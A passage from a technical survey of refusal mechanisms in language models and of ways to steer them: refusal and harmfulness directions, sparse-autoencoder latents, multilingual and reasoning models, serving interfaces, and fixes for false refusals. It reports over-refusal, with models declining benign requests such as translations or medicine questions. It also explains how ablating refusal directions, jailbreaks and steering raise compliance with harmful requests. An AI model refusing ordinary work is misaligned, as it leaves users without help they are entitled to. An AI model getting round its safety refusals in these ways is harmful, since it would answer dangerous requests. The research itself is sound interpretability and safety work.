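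To separate harmfulness from refusal, one study used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. It compared the activations for these requests with the mean activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. It made these comparisons at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

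| Request | Closer mean at the end of the request | Closer mean at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request formed groups according to whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template formed groups according to whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the refusal grouping appeared only in the later layers. These patterns are averages, and individual requests vary.

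Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference in means at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests could make a model refuse. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

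Both directions can produce refusals, so Zhao and colleagues used a task in which they would have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. A vector that makes the request seem harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only produces refusing language should leave it at "No". Both predictions held. With harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not.

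The harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse ordinary requests, which doesn't fit the explanation that the direction simply encourages the word "Certainly". That explanation is more plausible for Llama 2 and Qwen2, where the direction caused far fewer refusals.

The split between harmfulness and refusal helps explain what earlier experiments measured. Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from the template tokens, where, on this account, activations mostly reflect the decision to refuse. Removing such a vector may therefore leave the harmfulness signal intact. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, while prompts that used persuasion sometimes lowered both. They also found that fine-tuning models to answer harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness signal.

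They also used the harmfulness signal to detect harmful prompts. On persuasive prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, the signal identified 75% as harmful, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. Llama Guard 3 did better on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates, identifying 91% compared with 54% for the signal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal, one control

All of this work concerns harmful requests. Joad and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same direction when it declines because it lacks an ability or needs more information. For each of 11 sets of prompts, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 benign ones. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

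The directions differed considerably. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for refusals based on safety or policy were more similar to each other than to directions for refusals based on missing abilities or information.

Adding each direction still had much the same effect. On the test set of Joad and colleagues, refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts both started at 50%. Adding any of the 11 directions raised Gemma's rates to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on benign ones. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, because almost every correct refusal gained came with a new false refusal. The trade-off was the same when the directions were added more weakly, which matters because any effective vectors would look alike when refusal rates are near 100%. The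 main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's rates almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

Joad and colleagues found that which direction they added made little difference to whether the model refused, but changed how it worded its refusals. The direction derived from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one from requests for professional advice produced disclaimers. Directions from general safety prompts made the model talk about danger and illegality.

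Ablating the safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of prompts in the non-safety categories. Some of the drop in safety refusals was unavoidable because the test used prompts that the models had initially refused. The remaining refusals are more informative because they show that a model can lose most of its safety refusals and still decline many requests that it cannot carry out or interpret.

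Joad and colleagues also pooled harmful prompts that the models had refused and counted how many the models answered after each ablation. They compared directions computed from single categories with one computed from a mixture of all 11.

| Model | Single-category directions | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 1–74% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14% | 81% |

The mixed direction worked far more broadly, which suggests that all the categories share a component. The general safety direction turned only 2 to 14% of these refusals into answers, even though it had removed most safety refusals in the other test. How much a single direction removes evidently depends on the test prompts, and perhaps on how accurately the direction can be estimated from 32 examples of each kind.

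### What sparse autoencoders add

Single entries of an activation rarely have a clear meaning, because a model spreads each feature over many entries and uses each entry for many features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to untangle them. It rewrites an activation as a much longer list, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The entries of the list are latents. If latent *j* has value zⱼ and a fixed direction dⱼ, the rebuilt activation is, leaving out a constant term,

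x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training favours accurate rebuilding with few non-zero latents. As a result, many latents respond to something recognisable, such as requests that involve harassment.

Joad and colleagues used published autoencoders for Gemma and Llama, and scored each latent by how much more often it was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. A latent active on 70% of the first group and 5% of the second would score 0.65. For each category, they took the ten highest-scoring latents and averaged their directions. Adding this average made the models refuse both harmful and benign prompts more often, as adding the original directions had, while random latents had a much weaker effect. Vectors rebuilt from the refusal latents also closely resembled the original directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.85 and 0.97.

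The categories shared a small core of latents. Each also had latents found in only one or a few categories, such as those tied to legal disclaimers or to short "I don't understand" replies.

An invented example shows how a shared core can explain the steering results. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents the core, the second a moralising style and the third a confused style. The direction for moralising refusals is a = (1, 1, 0), and the one for confused refusals is b = (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5, within the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding either vector raises the core by the same amount, so either one makes the model refuse, but the style of the refusal depends on which vector is added.

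If a confused refusal has the activation (1, 0, 1), ablating the moralising direction leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1). Half the core component remains, so the model may still refuse. Ablating the average of the moralising and confused directions, (1, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, −0.5, 0.5), which has no core component. This would also explain why a mixed direction removes more kinds of refusal than a direction from one category. Real models are less tidy, but the example shows that different kinds of refusal can have distinct directions and still share a single control.

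The autoencoder evidence covers only two models and one token position, just before the reply. The meaning of the latents is less well established than their role in refusal, because a language model helped label them and some shared latents received a label about harm with one set of prompts and about ability with another.

### Other languages

Most of this research used English prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether a refusal direction found in one language works in others, using harmful and harmless requests machine-translated from English into 13 languages. Ablating the English direction increased compliance with harmful requests in every language. Ablating directions from German, Chinese and Thai did the same in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, raising compliance to nearly 90% or more. Adding a direction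 brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

The directions were roughly parallel across languages, which explains why they transfer. But unmodified models refused less reliably in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2% of the harmful requests in English, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to how clearly a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama, the two groups formed distinct clusters in English and overlapped more in other languages. Their measure of separation does not reliably predict refusal by itself, since it was higher for Yoruba than for German, where Llama refused nearly all harmful requests. Adding a direction also helped least in Yoruba, where it cut Gemma's compliance from 58% to 28%.

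Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, studied the gap more closely in 18 languages and three models. They trained probes, simple classifiers applied to the models' activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes worked well in most languages, including several in which the models often complied with harmful requests. In those languages, the activations still encoded the harm, but the signal along the refusal direction was too weak to trigger refusal reliably.

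In the two-dimensional example, suppose the model refuses whenever the component along r̂ exceeds 2.1, halfway between the harmless mean of −0.4 and the harmful mean of 4.6. A translated harmful request with a component of 1.5 stands out from typical harmless requests but falls below the threshold, so the model answers it. Ifebi and colleagues found a different problem in the languages with the least training data. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes did little better than chance in the later layers, so there was hardly any harm signal for a refusal direction to pick up.

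They also fitted five-dimensional refusal cones and found that only the first direction separated harmful from harmless requests across languages. The others added almost nothing to the separation outside English, or even reduced it. This result comes from recorded activations, not steering, so it doesn't show how the extra directions would affect a model's replies. A steering vector tested in English may carry over to languages in which the model already refuses well, but developers cannot rely on it in languages where the model refuses poorly.

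### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply, often many sentences long, and can decide whether to refuse at any point along the way. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studies four open-weight reasoning models. Three of them, Qwen3-8B and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, also learned to apply written safety rules in its reasoning.

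Researchers generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five replies from each chain. They scored every reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. Scores within a chain should vary as much as scores across chains if the chain has no influence, and hardly at all if it determines how far the model complies. For example, if every reply following one chain scores 0 and every reply following another scores 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across both chains together and 0 within each.

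Fixing the chain of thought reduced the variation in all four models, leaving an average standard deviation of only 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B. The chain therefore affects the outcome, but it may not decide every case. Many prompts led to refusal whatever chain the model wrote, and those refusals may have been determined before the reasoning began.

Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains of thought off after each sentence and let the model continue from there ten times, to find where the decision forms. They chose prompts for which the outcome depended heavily on the chain. In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, the first few sentences, and often the first alone, settled most of these cases. Even when two opening sentences had nearly the same meaning, one could lead to refusal in every continuation and the other to compliance in almost every one. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the other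 DeepSeek model, perhaps because both models had learned to imitate the same teacher model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried directional ablation. They computed the direction as the difference between a model's mean activations on prompts it consistently refused and on prompts it consistently answered, using activations from either the end of the prompt or the chain of thought. Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in models that do not reason first. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%, so the direction seems to carry information that these models also use for ordinary reasoning.

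## Choosing an interface: prompts, decoding, activations or weights

A developer who wants fewer false refusals or a warmer tone can change a model's input text, the way the software picks tokens, the activations or the weights. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) calls these the input, output, state and structural control surfaces. Its open-source toolkit, from IBM Research, lets developers test methods from all four on the same task, alone or combined.

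Let P(x; W) be the probabilities that a model with weights W gives to possible replies to a prompt x. In slightly adapted notation, the four kinds of control are:

- input: P(σ(x); W), where σ rewrites the prompt;
- output: d(P(x; W)), where d changes how the software turns probabilities into text;
- state: Pʰ(x; W), where h changes activations during the computation;
- structural: P(x; W′), where W′ is a changed set of weights.

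| Surface | What the developer supplies | Can one request go without it? | Cost of serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Instructions, perhaps with examples | Yes | Extra tokens to read |
| Output | Sampling settings, a rule or a scorer | Yes | Almost nothing for settings, several times the work for a search |
| State | A vector, or examples to compute one, and a strength | Yes, if the serving software allows it | Some speed, plus special software |
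| Structural | Training examples or edited weights | Yes with a separate adapter, otherwise only by running the original too | A little memory for an adapter, a full second copy otherwise |

### System prompts and chat templates

Not every model's chat template has a place for a system prompt. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* describes the option to add one as "used for models that support system prompts". vLLM is a widely used open-source inference engine that runs a model and serves its replies to many users at once.

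Each request can carry a different system prompt or none, but a system prompt gives the model more text to process. Adding a 400-token system prompt to a 50-token question makes the input nine times as long. Inference engines can often reuse the computation for opening text that many requests share, but the prompt still takes up space in the context window.

The chat template is usually configured on the server. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* lists it among the startup options, so an edited template can affect every user. Some templates also insert a default system prompt when the developer supplies none, so it is worth reading the full text that reaches the model before attributing a refusal to the weights.

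### Decoding controls

Decoding is the step that turns the model's scores for possible next tokens into an actual choice. The commonest control is temperature, T. If token *i* has score sᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σ e^(sⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives 60% to a token that opens a refusal and 40% to one that opens an answer. At T = 0.5 the split becomes 69% to 31%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the likelier token, so the model refuses every time. Lowering the temperature makes behaviour more consistent, but the more consistent behaviour may be the wrong one.

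A developer can also forbid certain tokens or force a fixed format. These rules constrain wording, so a model that can't write "Sorry" can still decline in other words. The developer can set the temperature and maximum length for each request, as an example in the vLLM documentation shows.

Other decoding methods generate several candidates and choose among them with a separate scorer. Generating eight full replies and keeping one takes about eight times as much compute as generating a single reply. Miehling and colleagues combined this kind of search with PASTA, a state control that increases the model's attention to chosen words in the prompt. On a small Qwen model, the combination could balance truthful and informative answers better than either method alone. They suspect that PASTA gave the search better candidates, but have not confirmed this.

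### Activation hooks and steering vectors

A hook is code that runs at a chosen point in the model's computation to read or change activations. To steer the model with a hook, the developer needs a vector, a place to add it, a strength and a rule for when to apply it. Many methods add the vector at every step of the reply, but conditional steering adds it only when the activations meet some test. Turning the hook off restores the model's original behaviour.

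One demonstration of the toolkit steers Llama 2 7B away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The prompt introduced a researcher with a strong opinion and asked whether the model agreed with a related claim. The original model agreed, while the steered model replied that it was only an AI assistant without personal opinions and described the lack of consensus. Miehling and colleagues call this reply more balanced, but it also avoids the question, so developers who steer for tone have reason to count refusals too.

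vLLM doesn't let developers change activations without added software. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe a plug-in that does. A configuration file specifies the vector, where to add it and how strongly, and individual requests can override these settings. *vLLM-Lens* is another plug-in that accepts vectors with each request. It has to track which operations belong to which user, because vLLM processes tokens from several requests together. For local use, Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, points to DwarfStar 4, a program that runs only that open-weight model and has steering built in.

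Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, measured how much steering slows generation in their own extension of vLLM. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one graphics card and added vectors of zeros, so that the replies stayed the same length. With many requests at once, steering at every layer cut tokens per second by 12.3% for short replies and 6.5% for long ones. With one request at a time, their figures imply larger losses of about 21% and 16%. The relative slowdown may be smaller in bigger models, where the rest of each layer takes much longer to compute.

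Research tools can be far slower. In the same tests, EasySteer produced long replies 22 times as fast as repeng, an older steering library. A slow tool is good enough for checking whether a vector works on a few hundred prompts, but its speed is a poor guide to what the finished service will cost.

### Adapters and hosted fine-tuning

Structural control covers everything from small adapters to full retraining. The most common adapter method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

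W′ = W + BA.

If the weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Leaving out BA restores the original model exactly. A developer can also merge BA into W, which removes the extra computation, but the server then no longer has the unmodified model to switch back to.

A server can keep one copy of the original weights and several adapters. In vLLM, users select an adapter by putting its name in the request field that normally names the model. The server can also load new adapters while it runs, but the documentation warns against doing this in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes a similar arrangement in Dynamo, its serving software, which loads and unloads adapters without restarting the machines that run the model.

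Full fine-tuning and direct weight editing produce a complete new model. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes 16 GB, so keeping both the original and the new model ready takes 32 GB, plus the memory that conversations need.

With a hosted fine-tuning service, the developer uploads examples and picks a model, and the provider trains an adapter or a full copy. The developer doesn't have to buy hardware, but may not be able to download the result. In that case, the developer can use the model only through the provider's interface, which may not allow steering or a custom template. The provider can also change its prices, filters or supported models.

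### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the three approaches on one task, getting a model to work a given concept into its replies. It used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and 500 concepts for each setting, including narrow ones such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept. The trained methods learned from up to 144 examples.

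A language-model judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three points: how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the user's instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which counts as zero if any part is zero. A fluent reply that fully expresses the concept but ignores the question therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

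| Method | What it changes | Mean score, 0–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained function | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Weights, through an adapter | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, through a trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, through an averaged vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, through one latent's direction | 0.165 |

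On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77, but the two were nearly level on the smaller model. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning even though it edits activations, so the gap between steering and fine-tuning depends partly on how the methods are classified. Among the methods they class as steering, only ReFT-r1 scored above the difference in means. Two other trained vectors scored below 0.1, so training a vector does not guarantee better control.

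The difference in means was also among the best methods for detecting whether a passage contained a concept. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore still be poor at controlling it, so a developer who finds a vector that separates warm replies from cold ones has to test whether adding it makes replies warmer.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA on AxBench when labelled examples guide the choice of latents. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. They trained small models to imitate the uneven pattern, and these models compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on steering towards a persona.

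The type of target also matters. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail. In one example, the broad target is to express autonomy, the narrower one is to express it through self-directed choice, and the most specific is to use the term "self-authored". The table gives their results for personality targets on Gemma 2 9B, again as a harmonic mean but on a scale of 0 to 4.

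| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference in means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

The averaged vector did as well as the prompt on a broad trait but had no effect on exact wording, where even the trained vector fell well short. Each level had only eight targets, so the small differences in the first column mean little, but the collapse in the last column also occurred in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Prompting was better overall across personality, sentiment and language features. Many of AxBench's concepts are narrow, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why steering did so badly there.

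A service that wants a generally warmer model could reasonably try either method, but one that wants every reply to mention a pharmacist needs a prompt or training.

### Where steering starts to damage the text

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025; Findings of EACL 2026) tested steering on summaries instead of short or multiple-choice answers. It used 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and computed each steering vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts. A strength of 1 adds the full difference between the two groups' mean activations, and a strength of 2 adds twice that.

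Text quality fell substantially at strengths above 2 in either direction. For toxicity, which safety training discourages, it fell sharply above 1. Sentiment could be steered further than toxicity without this loss, and in Llama 8B, similarity to reference summaries stayed stable at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. These results suggest that moving activations much further than the distance between typical examples is risky. The specific values can't be assumed safe for other models, because a vector's length depends on the examples and the layer.

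As the strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then repeated words associated with it. Changing sentiment caused more invention than changing readability. A test of fluency alone could miss the invented facts, because they can be written fluently.

Prompting had a negligible effect on quality. It was weaker than steering in small models and about equal in large ones. In Llama 1B, summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt. An encouraging prompt raised this to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2.

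Adding a prompt reduced the steering strength needed. In Gemma 12B, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as steering alone did at 1.5. The combination damaged text quality more at high strengths, but Braun and colleagues found that it gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate ones. They relied on automatic measures and English text. They also tested only one type of steering vector, and a trained vector might do better.

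When Miehling and colleagues used PASTA to make a model follow instructions more closely, reply quality and instruction following both fell once the steering strength passed a moderate level. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering for a harmless purpose, such as producing output in a fixed data format, can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### A worked choice: a health-information service

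Suppose a health-information service uses an open-weight model that refuses some ordinary questions about medicines, such as whether adults can take ibuprofen with paracetamol, and sounds curt when it does answer. The developer collects 200 ordinary questions and 100 requests that the service should refuse, such as how to sedate someone secretly. The original model refuses 40 of the ordinary questions and 92 of the harmful requests (all figures in this example are invented).

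The developer should first read the full text the model receives. An inherited instruction never to discuss treatment could explain the refusals, and deleting it might be enough to fix them. Asking each question several times also helps. If the model answers a question only some of the time, the decoding settings are contributing to the problem, but lowering the temperature would make the model refuse some of those questions consistently.

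The system prompt is the first interface to change because it is quick to write and easy to remove, does little harm to text quality and can express specific rules. It should describe the service's users, which questions to answer, which cases to refer to a pharmacist or doctor, and what tone to use. Testing the medicine rules and the tone instructions separately will show which of them affects refusals.

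Suppose the new prompt cuts refusals of ordinary questions from 40 to 12 and leaves refusals of harmful requests at 91. The developer should first read the 12 remaining refusals. If most of them concern a child's dose with no age or weight given, the model is right not to answer yet, and the developer has no reason to use a more invasive method.

An adapter is worth training if the model still refuses 30 ordinary questions after several rewrites of the prompt, or if every prompt that fixes those refusals also makes it answer harmful requests. Training examples can show the model which requests to answer and which to refuse, including pairs of questions that differ in one important detail. Fine-tuning can itself weaken refusals, so the developer has to retest the model on both ordinary and harmful requests afterwards. A plain steering vector is a worse choice for this problem because it pushes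 the model the same way on every request. When Joad and colleagues added refusal directions, correct and false refusals rose together.

If the refusals are fixed but the replies are still curt, mild steering on top of the prompt is a reasonable next trial, especially with a small model. Warmth is a broad trait, so a hundred or so pairs of warm and curt replies may be enough to compute a vector. The developer should compare the medical facts in steered and unsteered replies, since steering toward warmth could also add false reassurance. If steering introduces errors before it makes the replies noticeably warmer, the developer should drop the vector and train an adapter on accurate replies written in the desired tone.

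## Correcting false refusals while keeping warranted ones

Suppressing refusal altogether would stop a health service's model from refusing questions about medicines, but the model would then also explain how to sedate someone secretly. A good fix has to separate ordinary questions from the harmful requests they resemble. How to do that depends partly on why the model confuses them.

### Why models refuse benign requests

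Alarming words are a well-known cause of false refusals. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asked Llama 2 7B how to kill the lights in a room, and the model declined to encourage "harmful or violent activities".

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain how training can produce such errors. They fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but false refusals of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful also rose above 20%. When training makes a model more likely to refuse a request x, the probability of refusing another request x′ changes roughly as

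Δ P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where K measures how strongly a weight update for x also affects x′. K was high between harmful requests and benign ones that sounded like them, and it stayed high throughout training. Their examples include a question about how to "eliminate jobs at my company" and one about "terminating people I don't like".

Stock phrases may make false refusals more common. Li and colleagues found that 72% of GPT-4o's refusals without a stated reason were identical. Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Refuse without Refusal* that repeating a stock refusal across training examples teaches a model to link it to superficial features of harmful requests.

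A model can also refuse a text-processing task such as translation because the text is about a sensitive topic. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on a range of such tasks. The model falsely refused 37% of translation requests, 28% of requests to classify sentiment and 24% of requests for keywords, but under 2% of requests to label parts of speech. The researchers count any refusal of a benign task as false, whatever the text contains. That is reasonable for translating a question about making chlorine gas at home, one of their examples, but less so for translating instructions that work.

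Prompts meant to reassure or restrain a model can cause unwanted refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that models refused more often when requests invoked legal authority, and notes that explicit authorisation had a similar effect in cybersecurity. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemma 7B the default system prompt from Llama 2, the share of difficult benign prompts it answered fell from 61% to 25%.

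Emotional wording also causes false refusals. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts either a calm or a distressed opening before the same request. Changing the opening from calm to distressed raised the share of benign requests refused from 17% to 21% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6% to 23% for Qwen3-8B. In one case, Llama explained how to write a story involving deception when the user sounded calm, but declined and suggested a mental health professional when the user sounded distressed.

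### Why a global shift is a poor remedy

Joad and colleagues found that adding a refusal direction raises both correct and false refusals. Removing one lowers both. When Maskey and colleagues ablated the general refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. In a separate comparison that also measured false refusals, those fell by 30 percentage points, from 55% to 25%, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 45 points, from 65% to 20%.

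The activations may explain this. In the middle layers, they clustered by task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. Falsely refused requests lay among the answered requests for the same task, shifted slightly in a direction that varied by task. The direction varied less for harmful requests.

Suppose a harmful request shifts an activation by (3, 3), while an alarming phrase in a translation task shifts it by (0, 1). Ablating the (3, 3) direction removes all of the harmful request's shift but only reduces the translation task's shift to (−0.5, 0.5), so part of the false-refusal signal remains.

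This contrast was clear only in Llama, where a single direction captured 80% of the variation among harmful-refusal directions but only 47% among false-refusal directions. The figures were 79% and 75% in Qwen2.5 7B, and 74% and 67% in Gemma 3 4B, so a global direction may fit false refusals better in those models than in Llama.

Maskey and colleagues also tested task-dependent steering. It cut Llama's false refusals from 55% to 0%, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 65% to 30%. This is a better tradeoff than global ablation offers, though the drop in harmful-request refusals would still be too large for most public services. The researchers recommend restricting such methods to tasks the developer has already identified as benign.

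### A separate vector for false refusals

An earlier approach was to compute a vector for false refusals and remove the part it shares with warranted ones. Wang and colleagues subtracted a model's mean activation on ordinary harmless prompts from its mean on harmless prompts that it tended to refuse. If w is this difference and r̂ is the true refusal direction, with length 1, the corrected vector is

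w′ = w − λ(w · r̂) r̂.

With λ = 1, w′ is perpendicular to r̂. The developer then ablates the direction of w′, either while the model runs or by editing the weights beforehand. Editing the weights adds no computation when the model runs.

For example, let r̂ = (1, 0) and w = (3, 4), and take a harmful request with activation (5, 1). Ablating the direction of w lowers the request's refusal component from 5 to about 2.7. The corrected vector is (0, 4), and ablating its direction leaves (5, 0), which keeps the refusal component at 5. With λ = 0.5, the refusal component falls to about 4.1.

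Tests on Llama 2 7B show how much the correction matters. The benign prompts came from the hardest part of OR-Bench.

| Direction ablated | Harmful requests answered | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% |
| False refusal, uncorrected | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal, corrected | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Wang and colleagues tested the corrected vector on Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. False refusals on the OR-Bench prompts fell by 13 to 51 percentage points. On the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, compliance rose by at most two requests. On another set of harmful requests, Llama 2 7B's compliance rose somewhat more, from 1.6% to 5.4%.

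Lowering λ makes a model answer more borderline questions. With full correction, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. A slightly lower value produced a muddled reply warning that decapitation could harm the fish's health, and an even lower value produced ordinary instructions. In most of the models, compliance with harmful requests also rose as λ fell, so λ needs to be tuned using both borderline and harmful prompts.

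### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional activation steering leaves the activations alone unless they match a chosen pattern. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use one vector, c, to recognise a type of request and another, v, to change the response. In its basic form, the rule is

h′ = h + αv if |h · c| / (|h| |c|) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise.

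The left side of the condition is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the activation h and c. With c = (1, 0) and a threshold of θ = 0.7, an activation of (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.8 and triggers steering, while (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6 and does not. Depending on the layer, the rule may instead trigger steering when the value is less than θ.

Lee and colleagues used this rule to make models refuse harmful requests more often. They tested seven models on 450 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows results for three of the models.

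| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8%, 90.7% | 0%, 2.2% |
| OLMo | 53.1%, 86.2% | 5.2%, 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3%, 83.3% | 1.0%, 2.4% |

Unconditional steering made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. *PatchBench* (2026) likewise found that such steering noticeably worsens performance on benign prompts. But Lee and colleagues' harmless prompts included questions such as which countries use the euro, so the low refusal rates don't show whether the condition distinguishes "kill the lights" from a threat.

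To reduce false refusals, a developer can reverse the rule and subtract the refusal vector when the condition holds. Lee and colleagues showed that this can suppress refusals on chosen topics. A condition that detects only whether a request is about health would also weaken refusals of harmful health requests, so the developer needs one that separates harmful from harmless requests within the topic. *GAPS* (Haider, 2026) refines the method by also choosing which entries of the activation to change, but it still needs a good condition.

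### Correcting for emotional wording

EmoRSS, the method that Miao and colleagues propose, targets the difference between calm and distressed versions of the same request. It first finds the layer where activations best separate refusals from answers. It then selects the sparse-autoencoder latents whose directions lie closest to refusal and averages how much distressed wording changes them. Converting that average back into an activation vector e gives the rule

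h′ = h − ρe,

where ρ sets the strength. The method applies the change once, just before the model starts its reply.

| Model | Benign requests refused, before and after | Harmful requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4%, 7.3% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9%, 7.3% | 0.5%, 2.1% |

Miao and colleagues obtained these results on requests they had set aside for testing, all of which had distressed openings. Ablating the general refusal direction did worse on the same requests, raising Llama's false refusals to 26% and its harmful compliance to 3.7%. A prompt meant to reduce false refusals lowered Llama's rate but raised Qwen's to 41%.

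Subtracting the shift at its measured size reduced false refusals much less, to 18.8% in Llama and 18.0% in Qwen. The results in the table required a much larger subtraction, so they don't show that the measured shift explains most of the refusals. The larger subtraction also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.0% to 61.5%, while Llama's rose slightly.

Refusal rates also do not count replies that comfort the user without answering. Miao and colleagues therefore read the replies to 128 benign requests per model. Useful answers rose from 98 to 112 in Llama and from 110 to 119 in Qwen. Some answers also became less sympathetic, which could be a drawback in a service for distressed people.

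A developer can also adjust refusals during decoding. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that even when a model falsely refuses, the candidate tokens still include some that could begin an answer. Its method raises or lowers the probability of refusal tokens depending on the request. Across five datasets, it cut false refusals by an average of 10.35% and slightly increased refusals of malicious requests.

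### Training on contrasting examples

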